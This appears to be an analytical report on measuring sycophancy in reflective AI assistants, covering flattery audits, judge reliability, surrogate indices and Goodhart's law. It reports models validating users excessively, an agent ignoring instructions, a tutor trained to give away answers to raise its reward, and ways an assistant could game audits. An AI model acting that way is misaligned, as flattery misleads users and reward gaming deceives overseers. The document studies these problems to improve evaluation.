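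They tagged each of the agent's replies with whichever of nine labels applied. The labels included open questions, validation, challenges, advice, and decision demands, in which the agent asks the user to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. They also rated how sure users sounded about their plans, from 1 to 5.

Two people independently coded 100 of the agent's replies and 100 of the users'. Their kappa was at least 0.65 for ten of the twelve things they coded, but only 0.34 for challenges. They agreed on whether there was a challenge in 93% of replies, mostly because neither saw one.

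The researchers then tested four LLM judges against the human labels. For challenges, one judge reached a kappa of 0.85, and the other three scored between 0.20 and 0.39. A team that chose one of those three because it did well on other labels would have got a poor count of challenges, the behaviour that matters most for reflection. The 0.85 is also less certain than it looks, because the comparison left out replies on which the two human coders disagreed, presumably the hardest ones, and the coders' figures imply that both saw a challenge in only a few of the 100 replies.

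The table compares some of the instructions with what the agent did. The first version of the prompt went to students, and the second to a national sample.

| Instruction | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | 72% of replies did |
| End the session in a set way | Second | 98% of sessions did |
| Ask only one question at a time | First | 39% of replies demanded two or more answers |
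| Get at least 15 responses from the user | First | 7% of sessions did |
| Don't be overly agreeable or validate everything | Second | 52% of replies contained validation |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | 1.2% of replies contained a challenge |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only instructions whose results could be checked by counting, and none about its manner. They acknowledge that it ignored some countable instructions too, namely the rules about single questions and 15 responses. Their conclusion about manner is broader than their evidence, because both prompts asked for a warm or friendly tone and none of the nine labels measured that. The share of replies containing validation also fell from 84% under the first prompt, which mildly warned against it, to 52% under the second, which warned more firmly. The firmer warning may have partly worked, although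 the participants had changed too.

The result for challenges is more convincing. The second prompt asked for them and the first didn't, yet the rate was almost the same, at 1.2% and 1.1% of replies. The result looks very different when counted by user instead of by reply. With the second prompt, only about one reply in 80 contained a challenge, but 45% of users received at least one over their four sessions. An audit that reported only the 45% would make the agent sound much more demanding than it was.

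The validation rate includes brief openings such as "Great", but the agent gave praise with some content in about a third of its replies. It validated users about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and 67% of the time after they committed to something. Users could learn very little about the quality of an idea from such praise.

### Whether following the instructions helped

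Nepal and colleagues also compared the agent's behaviour with users' survey answers. They tested 48 combinations of a day's conversation and that evening's mood or outlook, and found no reliable link. They then ran 32 tests of whether behaviour over the whole programme predicted users' final answers. Only one link remained after they corrected for the number of tests. Users who had received more decision demands had more doubts about their career at the end (β = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36), after adjusting for their doubts at the start, age and gender.

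The agent was following its script when it asked for those decisions, so complying with a prompt doesn't prove that users benefit. The control group's form also asked people to decide, but only once. The agent almost always asked again when someone gave an answer that wasn't a decision, such as a mixture of two options. It did so after about 15% of the 1,145 demands that users answered. Just over half of the repeated demands produced a commitment, but these users sounded less certain than others who committed (3.82 compared with about 4.3 out of 5).

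Indecisive people may have received more repeated questions and also had more doubts later. Adjusting for their initial doubts only partly solves this problem. The link was weaker and not significant in the student sample (β = 0.10), and two related predictions that the researchers had written down in advance both failed. The researchers reasonably describe pressure to decide as a candidate explanation. A study could test this by randomly assigning users to an agent that accepts "I'm not sure" or to one that asks again.

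Praise had no detectable link to any outcome, although the share of replies containing it ranged from 24% to 73% across users. This is some evidence against the idea that flattery caused the loss of commitment. But everyone received a fair amount of praise, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. It provides even less evidence about the value of challenges, because there were so few.

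Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing instructions about manner with ones that are easier to check. For example, an agent could ask for each decision once and never praise an option in the same reply that asks the user to choose. A second model could write one counterpoint per session, with a record of whether the user saw it. Nepal and colleagues claim only that a failure would be easier to notice, not that these rules would work better.

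### How much more often models take the user's side than people do

Knowing that an assistant agrees with users in half its replies is more useful if we also know how often people would agree. For this comparison, Cheng and colleagues used the action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the user's action / replies that explicitly affirm it or explicitly don't.

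If 60 of 100 replies affirm what the user did, 20 disapprove and 20 do neither, the rate is 60 / 80, or 75%. Cheng and colleagues used an LLM judge to label replies from 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven models with publicly available weights. The user messages came from three collections.

| Messages | Number | Human rate | Average rate for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
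| Reddit posts whose authors the voters judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where voters had ruled against the author. The third collection includes someone considering copying a former supervisor's signature onto their work.

Their headline finding, that models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans", almost certainly refers to percentage points. For general advice, they describe 48% as the difference from the human baseline of 39%, which puts the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at only 58%. For the Reddit posts, the human baseline is zero, so a relative increase would be meaningless. The 49% also matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7.

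The formula leaves out replies that don't take a side. For general advice, the typical model had only 885 replies in the denominator, or 29% of the total, and for harmful actions it had 22%. This is a serious drawback for auditing a reflective assistant. If an assistant answers 95 of 100 messages with a neutral question and affirms the user in four of the other five replies, its endorsement rate is 80%, even though it rarely took the user's side. An audit should report the share of neutral replies next to the endorsement rate.

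### The same model in an app and through an API

Cheng and some of the same researchers also built ELEPHANT, a broader test of how far models protect a user's self-image. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases on average, compared with 22% for humans. The models also sided with the user against the Reddit voters' verdict 42% of the time, ranging from 18% to 65%.

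In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran a version of ELEPHANT on newer models in April and May 2026. They sent the same messages through both an application programming interface (API) and the consumer version. Most researchers test models through an API, which lets software send messages to a model directly, while ordinary users see the consumer version, which may have extra instructions, safety filters or memory.

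The researchers measured four behaviours on posts from the Reddit forum. Validation means affirming the user's feelings or perspective, and indirectness means softening criticism or guidance. A model accepts the user's framing if it doesn't question how the user describes the situation. For the fourth behaviour, they presented each conflict once from each person's point of view and counted how often the model told both people they were not in the wrong. Each cell in the table gives the rate through the API, then the rate in the consumer version.

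| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Accepts framing | Sides with both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96%, 96% | 75%, 92% | 63%, 93% | 20%, 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82%, 93% | 33%, 64% | 45%, 60% | 22%, 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74%, 89% | 39%, 61% | 63%, 59% | 11%, 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89%, 90% | 40%, 46% | 62%, 63% | 82%, 43% |

The consumer versions were usually more sycophantic, but DeepSeek's consumer version sided with both people much less often than its API version. An auditor who tests only the API can therefore underestimate or overestimate how sycophantic the consumer version is. Klem and Peters couldn't identify which feature of the products caused the differences.

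The first three columns come from an LLM judge, GPT-4o, whose labels agreed poorly with those of two human coders. Its kappa with each coder was between 0.19 and 0.34, depending on the behaviour, compared with 0.36 to 0.62 between the coders. In the sample that all three labelled, GPT-4o labelled 53% of replies as accepting the user's framing, while the coders labelled 31% and 36% that way. The percentages in those columns are therefore probably too high. The differences between the two versions are more trustworthy, provided the judge makes similar mistakes with both.

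The last column doesn't depend on a judge, because the models had to answer with a one-word verdict. But this test is very different from reflection, since a model can't say that both people behaved badly or ask what happened next. A team with a reflective assistant could give it the same pairs of stories and compare the questions it asks each person. If it asks the husband how his wife might have felt but never asks the wife how he might have felt, it has taken a side without giving a verdict.

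### How users rated worrying conversations with Claude

Tests with prepared messages show how an assistant can behave, but not how often it does so with its own users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The work came mostly from Anthropic. They looked for three ways in which an assistant could disempower someone:

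- Reality distortion could happen if Claude confirmed a false or unsupported belief, such as a claim that the government was plotting against the user.
- Value judgement distortion could happen if users let Claude decide what was right, for example by asking it whether their partner was a bad person.
- Action distortion could happen if users handed over important personal decisions, such as what to write to someone they were breaking up with.

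A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, then Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of all three in each remaining one as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe ratings were most common for potential reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Reflective assistants deal mainly with subjects like relationships and lifestyle, so Claude's overall average would be a misleading benchmark for them.

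Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a judge that rated every conversation mild would be within one level of every human rating except severe.

Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated thumbs-up more often than average. So were conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Thumbs-up ratings were well below average when users seemed to regret acting on Claude's advice or adopting its moral judgement.

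We would expect this pattern if people notice a message they regret sending more easily than a false belief. But people choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users may have liked these conversations because they got a clear answer or a well-written message, so the study doesn't prove that they liked them because of the potential for harm.

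Some users came back to say that a message Claude had drafted for them felt inauthentic or had damaged a relationship. Signs of this kind of harm appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, probably an underestimate because most people wouldn't return to the same chat to report it. The transcripts also wouldn't show whether a user who asked Claude to judge their partner later thought it over and disagreed.

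### Who can carry out an audit

Developers are in the best position to audit an assistant because they have the real conversations, can test a version before release, and can fix what they find. But they also have reasons to choose flattering criteria or keep bad results private. Sharma and colleagues published the prompts they used for their ratings, so other companies could apply the same criteria to their own assistants.

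Outside researchers can send prepared messages to the public version of an assistant. Klem and Peters have released software that automates this, but companies can block automated visitors or change the product during a study. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model between two stages of their study, so they had to select the older model explicitly to finish. Researchers can also ask users to donate transcripts, which show real use over time. But donors may leave out embarrassing conversations, which are often the ones where the assistant's reaction matters most.

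Privacy limits all of these approaches. Reflective conversations are full of details about partners, parents and employers who never agreed to take part, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. Nepal and colleagues found no direct identifiers in their transcripts, but paraphrased conversations instead of quoting them because other details might still identify people. To use LLM judges, they also had to send the text to outside companies.

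Anthropic's analysis used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and summarises them so that researchers don't have to read them individually. This protects users' privacy but makes the results harder to check, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that some summaries weren't entirely faithful to the conversations. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone kept returning with the same problem.

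Regulators could require an audit before a company releases an assistant or significantly changes it. Cheng and colleagues argue that outside accountability may be necessary because users prefer sycophantic models, which gives developers little reason to fix them. A useful requirement would specify the behaviours to test, make the company test the version that users will get, and have people check a sample of the labels. Some tests would have to stay secret, or the company could train its assistant to pass them. The auditor should also repeat the tests after release, since a long conversation history can make an assistant more agreeable.

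Several bills in the United States take a different approach. California's SB 1119, as Ye and colleagues note, defines an excessively sycophantic chatbot by its likely effect on users, including whether it would impair their "autonomy, decision making, or choice". This is closer to what people care about than a count of compliments is. But an auditor couldn't establish such an effect from transcripts alone, and would also need evidence from users about how they make decisions after talking to the chatbot.

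## Combining the measures, and how each can be gamed

Evidence about how people make decisions months after using an assistant comes too late to guide most releases. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within a week of rolling it out. If a team waited six months to judge each version, it would usually have replaced that version already.

Other online services have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed it. The platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months, but the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, so they have to predict later results from early ones.

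### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome that nobody has observed yet. Cancer researchers, for example, may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. For a reflective assistant, the late outcome Y could be a user's score on an unaided test after six months. S would be the early measurements, such as satisfaction and a test on day 10, and X would be what the company knew about the user at the start. The method has three steps:

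1. In past data on users with a known Y, fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Randomly give new users the old or the new version, and record their S and X.
3. Predict Y for each new user, and compare the average prediction between the two versions.

If the model is linear, the last step reduces to

predicted effect on Y = g₁ × (effect on S₁) + g₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

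where each g is the weight of that measurement in the past data.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a randomised trial of job training for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Using only the first 18 months of Riverside data and a model fitted to data from three other places in California, they predicted a rise of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect in the first 18 months would last gives 11.7 points, which is too high because the effect faded.

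The method rests on three assumptions. In the symbols below, W is the version a user gets, P is the dataset they belong to (past or new), ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given".

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) \| X | Among similar users, who gets which version is unrelated to how they would do with either. Random assignment ensures this. |
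| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y \| S, X | Among new users with the same early measurements and traits, the version says nothing more about the late outcome. |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y \| S, X | The same early measurements and traits predict the same late outcome in both datasets. |

Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to defend, because it requires the version to affect the late outcome only through the early measurements. It also fails if an unmeasured trait, such as curiosity, raises both the early measurements and the late outcome, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) analyses. A company can't test surrogacy with the two datasets alone, because neither records both the version and the late outcome for the same people.

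Athey and colleagues could test it because they had the full Riverside data. With 18 months of surrogates, they found no sign that surrogacy failed for employment. Comparability did fail by a small but statistically clear amount, though the prediction was still good. But without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would have been compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

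### A prediction with the wrong sign

In this invented example, a company has six-month data on its current assistant and is testing a more flattering version. Half the users are keen and half are casual. Satisfaction runs from 1 to 5, and understanding is a score out of 100 on an unaided test after six months.

| | Satisfaction, current | Understanding, current | Satisfaction, flattering | Understanding, flattering |
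|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 4.5 | 70 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Casual users | 3.5 | 50 | 3.8 | 44 |
| Average | 4.0 | 60 | 4.3 | 54 |

With either version, users who are one point more satisfied score 20 points higher, because keen users enjoy the sessions more and learn more from them. After ten days the company knows only that the flattering version has raised satisfaction by 0.3, so it predicts that understanding will rise by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, but understanding falls by 6. Surrogacy fails because, among equally satisfied users, those with the flattering version score 12 points lower.

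An unaided test on day 10 could have exposed the mistake. Suppose that when the past data include this test, each point on it predicts 0.8 points of later understanding, and each point of satisfaction predicts only 2. If the flattering version raises satisfaction by 0.3 points and lowers the test score by 8, the predicted effect is 0.3 × 2 − 8 × 0.8 = −5.8, close to the true effect. It would also help to count the objections users can raise to their own plans and to ask whether they have talked to anyone else. More questions about satisfaction wouldn't help much, because flattery would probably raise those answers too.

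Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people who don't want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would make the prediction less biased.

It is unclear how often reversals like this happen. The workshop participants thought them rare, and Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But that analysis compared early and late values of the same outcome, and predicting understanding from satisfaction is much harder. The known reversals often involve content quality. When Facebook switched off some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after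 two years. Flattery seems closer to clickbait than to a typical change at Netflix, although nobody has run the equivalent two-year test on an assistant.

### When a measure becomes a target

Even a surrogate that has worked for years can stop working once a company starts to optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

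Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The examples here are about assistants.

- **Regressional:** The measure and the goal don't match perfectly, so the version with the best satisfaction score may owe part of its lead to charm or luck.
- **Extremal:** The relationship changes at extreme values. Two hard questions in a session may make users think, while twenty may make them type anything to get to the end.
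- **Causal:** People who understand more may write longer reflections, but making everyone write more won't necessarily make them understand more.
- **Adversarial:** Someone games the measure on purpose, such as a team whose bonus depends on it.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the extremal kind is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because a measure can look sound when lightly optimised and then fail abruptly when pushed harder. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that a long tail of very large gaps favours the harmful form.

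An experiment with AI tutors shows how quickly optimisation can spoil a sensible measure. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to help simulated students with mathematics problems. The reward was the share of the student's final answers that were correct, minus a penalty λ if an LLM judge found that the model had given away the answer or taught badly.

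| Tutor | Rise in students' success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer | Teaching quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained without a penalty (λ = 0) | 36.2 points | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained with a penalty (λ = 0.75) | 25.3 points | 10.6% | 3.9 |

The simulated students could see the conversation when they answered, so the easiest way to raise their success rate was to tell them the answer. A company that looked only at the first column would have picked the worst tutor. The study doesn't show what human students would have learned from any of these tutors.

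### Gaming the better measures

Replacing satisfaction with a better measure doesn't remove the problem, because companies can game that measure too, even without meaning to. If a team keeps releasing whichever version scores best, it may select for tricks it never noticed.

An assistant can raise the depth scores that coders give users' entries by supplying reflective phrases. If it invites users to finish the sentence "I used to assume that…", many of their entries will appear to describe a changed assumption. Coders need to see the full conversation to discount such phrases, as they do with borrowed ideas.

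If an audit counts questions, the assistant can score well by ending every reply with "What do you think?" Stricter criteria help, but a trivial objection can still satisfy a criterion like "raises an objection." Auditors could ask people who know the subject to review a sample of the objections and judge whether each one deserved an answer.

The assistant can game unaided tests by coaching users for them. If a test asks for three reasons against a career plan, users who have learned to write "money, time and location" about any plan will get good marks without having examined their own. Athey and colleagues note that using several tests as surrogates reduces the problem of "teaching to the test". Questions about an unfamiliar case would also make the stock answer less useful.

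Late endorsement may be the easiest to inflate, because people tend to believe they have grown whether or not they have. In *From chump to champ* (2001), people judged their distant past selves more harshly than their present selves, even when ratings made at each time showed no improvement. In *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes*, a study of stem-cell transplant patients, the growth patients reported looking back correlated only 0.25 with the change between their earlier and later ratings. An assistant that regularly tells users how far they have come could strengthen this belief without changing anything else. This is another reason to rely on what users wrote at the start rather than on what they remember.

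### Keeping the measures honest

The most useful safeguard is to withhold some measures from the product team. The team can work with satisfaction and the day-10 test, while a separate group keeps another test hidden from the team and uses it only to approve or reject a finished version. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues similarly kept the teaching quality score out of the reward. They also used a different LLM judge to check for leaked answers after training, but gave it the same instructions as one of the training judges, so a gap in those instructions could have gone unnoticed.

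A held-back test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the team submits version after version until one passes, it is still optimising for the test, only more slowly. The evaluators should limit the number of attempts and replace the test from time to time.

Rotating the questions can also reveal coaching. Suppose average scores on questions that have been in use for a year rise from 60% to 72%, while scores on equally hard new questions rise from 60% to 62%. Most of the apparent improvement is then specific to the old questions. Evaluators need to keep some old questions in the test to make this comparison.

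Outside raters can code reflections and transcripts without knowing which version produced them, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result. Fluent writing can still fool them, so they need the same evidence rules that good coders follow.

Finally, a company has to run some long experiments to check whether its surrogates still work. Sigerson and colleagues report that participants broadly agreed that even a few are valuable. They also note that companies stop obviously bad experiments early, which leaves less evidence on how well surrogates predict harm than on how well they predict benefit. For a reflective assistant, it would be worth following users of a rejected flattering version for six months after they return to the normal one, provided the early results showed no serious harm.

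### A published list of measures

Zhou (2025), in *Beyond Chat*, proposes measures for assistants that act as companions, coaches, mediators or curators of information. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. Its coaches are the closest to reflective assistants, and Zhou sensibly wants to judge them by whether people's skills improve over time. The list of long-term measures has four parts:

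| Measure | What Zhou includes | Difficulty for a reflective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Duration and frequency of use | Can rise with benefit, confusion or compulsive use |
| Progress | Skill mastery, test performance, confidence | Confidence can rise without the other two |
| Emotional well-being | Self-reported stress, loneliness, satisfaction | Honest doubt may lower it for a while |
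| Dependency | Signs such as less willingness to seek other support | May look like successful engagement in the logs |

The list clearly improves on measuring satisfaction and accuracy alone, particularly because it includes dependency. But Zhou counts both sustained engagement and avoiding over-dependence as goals, without explaining how to tell engagement from over-dependence when someone uses the assistant for two hours every night. If a company added the four parts into one score, more hours of use could offset a loss of skill.

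Duration and frequency would be more useful as background information. They show how much people used the assistant, which helps explain the other results, but they shouldn't count toward its score. The company could then require a minimum result on unaided progress and set a maximum level of dependency, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

### An evaluation of a career-reflection assistant

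Suppose a company claims that using its assistant for ten days deepens people's understanding of their career choices. An evaluator could randomly assign people to use the assistant, a form with the same questions, or an ordinary assistant on the same model. Each group could start with about 560 people to allow for dropout.

| When | What people do without any AI | What else the evaluator collects |
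|---|---|---|
| Day 0, before assignment | Give reasons for and against their current plan, say what would change their mind, and advise a stranger with a career dilemma | Career commitment, forecasts such as "70% likely that I'll apply by March", and how clear the choice feels |
| Day 10 | Give their reasons again, explain why a sensible person might choose differently, and advise on a new dilemma | Satisfaction, whether they would rather have used the assistant less, and an audit of the transcripts |
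| Month 6 | Explain what they did and why, and advise on a third dilemma | What happened to the forecasts and plans, whom they consulted, whether they still use an assistant, and whether they endorse their decision |

Coders who don't know which group each user is in mark the explanations and advice. Before the trial starts, the evaluator names the month-6 reasoning score as the main outcome and the form as the main comparison, and decides what advantage would be too small to matter, say 0.2 standard deviations.

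The result would count against the company's claim if the assistant's users reasoned no better than the form's users at month 6 and the 95% confidence interval ruled out an advantage of 0.2. An interval from −0.13 to 0.15 would rule it out, while one from −0.04 to 0.24 would be inconclusive. Higher satisfaction, a stronger feeling of clarity or warmer endorsement wouldn't change this conclusion. Alongside the first interval, they would most likely mean that the assistant had made people feel they understood more.

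Other results would narrow the claim. An advantage on day 10 that disappeared by month 6 would suggest that the understanding didn't last. If people reasoned better about their own plan but not about the strangers' dilemmas, the assistant may have helped with one decision without teaching them anything they could apply to others. The evaluator should then check the transcripts to see whether the assistant supplied the better reasons.

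The evaluator wouldn't count a fall in commitment, like the one in the career-reflection trial by Soh and colleagues, for or against the assistant before looking at people's reasons for doubt and the steps they had taken since.

The same trial can test the company's surrogates, because it records the version, the early measurements and the late outcome for the same people. The evaluator predicts the month-6 score from the day-0 and day-10 measurements, then checks whether adding the person's group improves the prediction. If it does, the assistant changed something that the day-10 measurements don't capture, and the company shouldn't rely on them alone to approve its next version.
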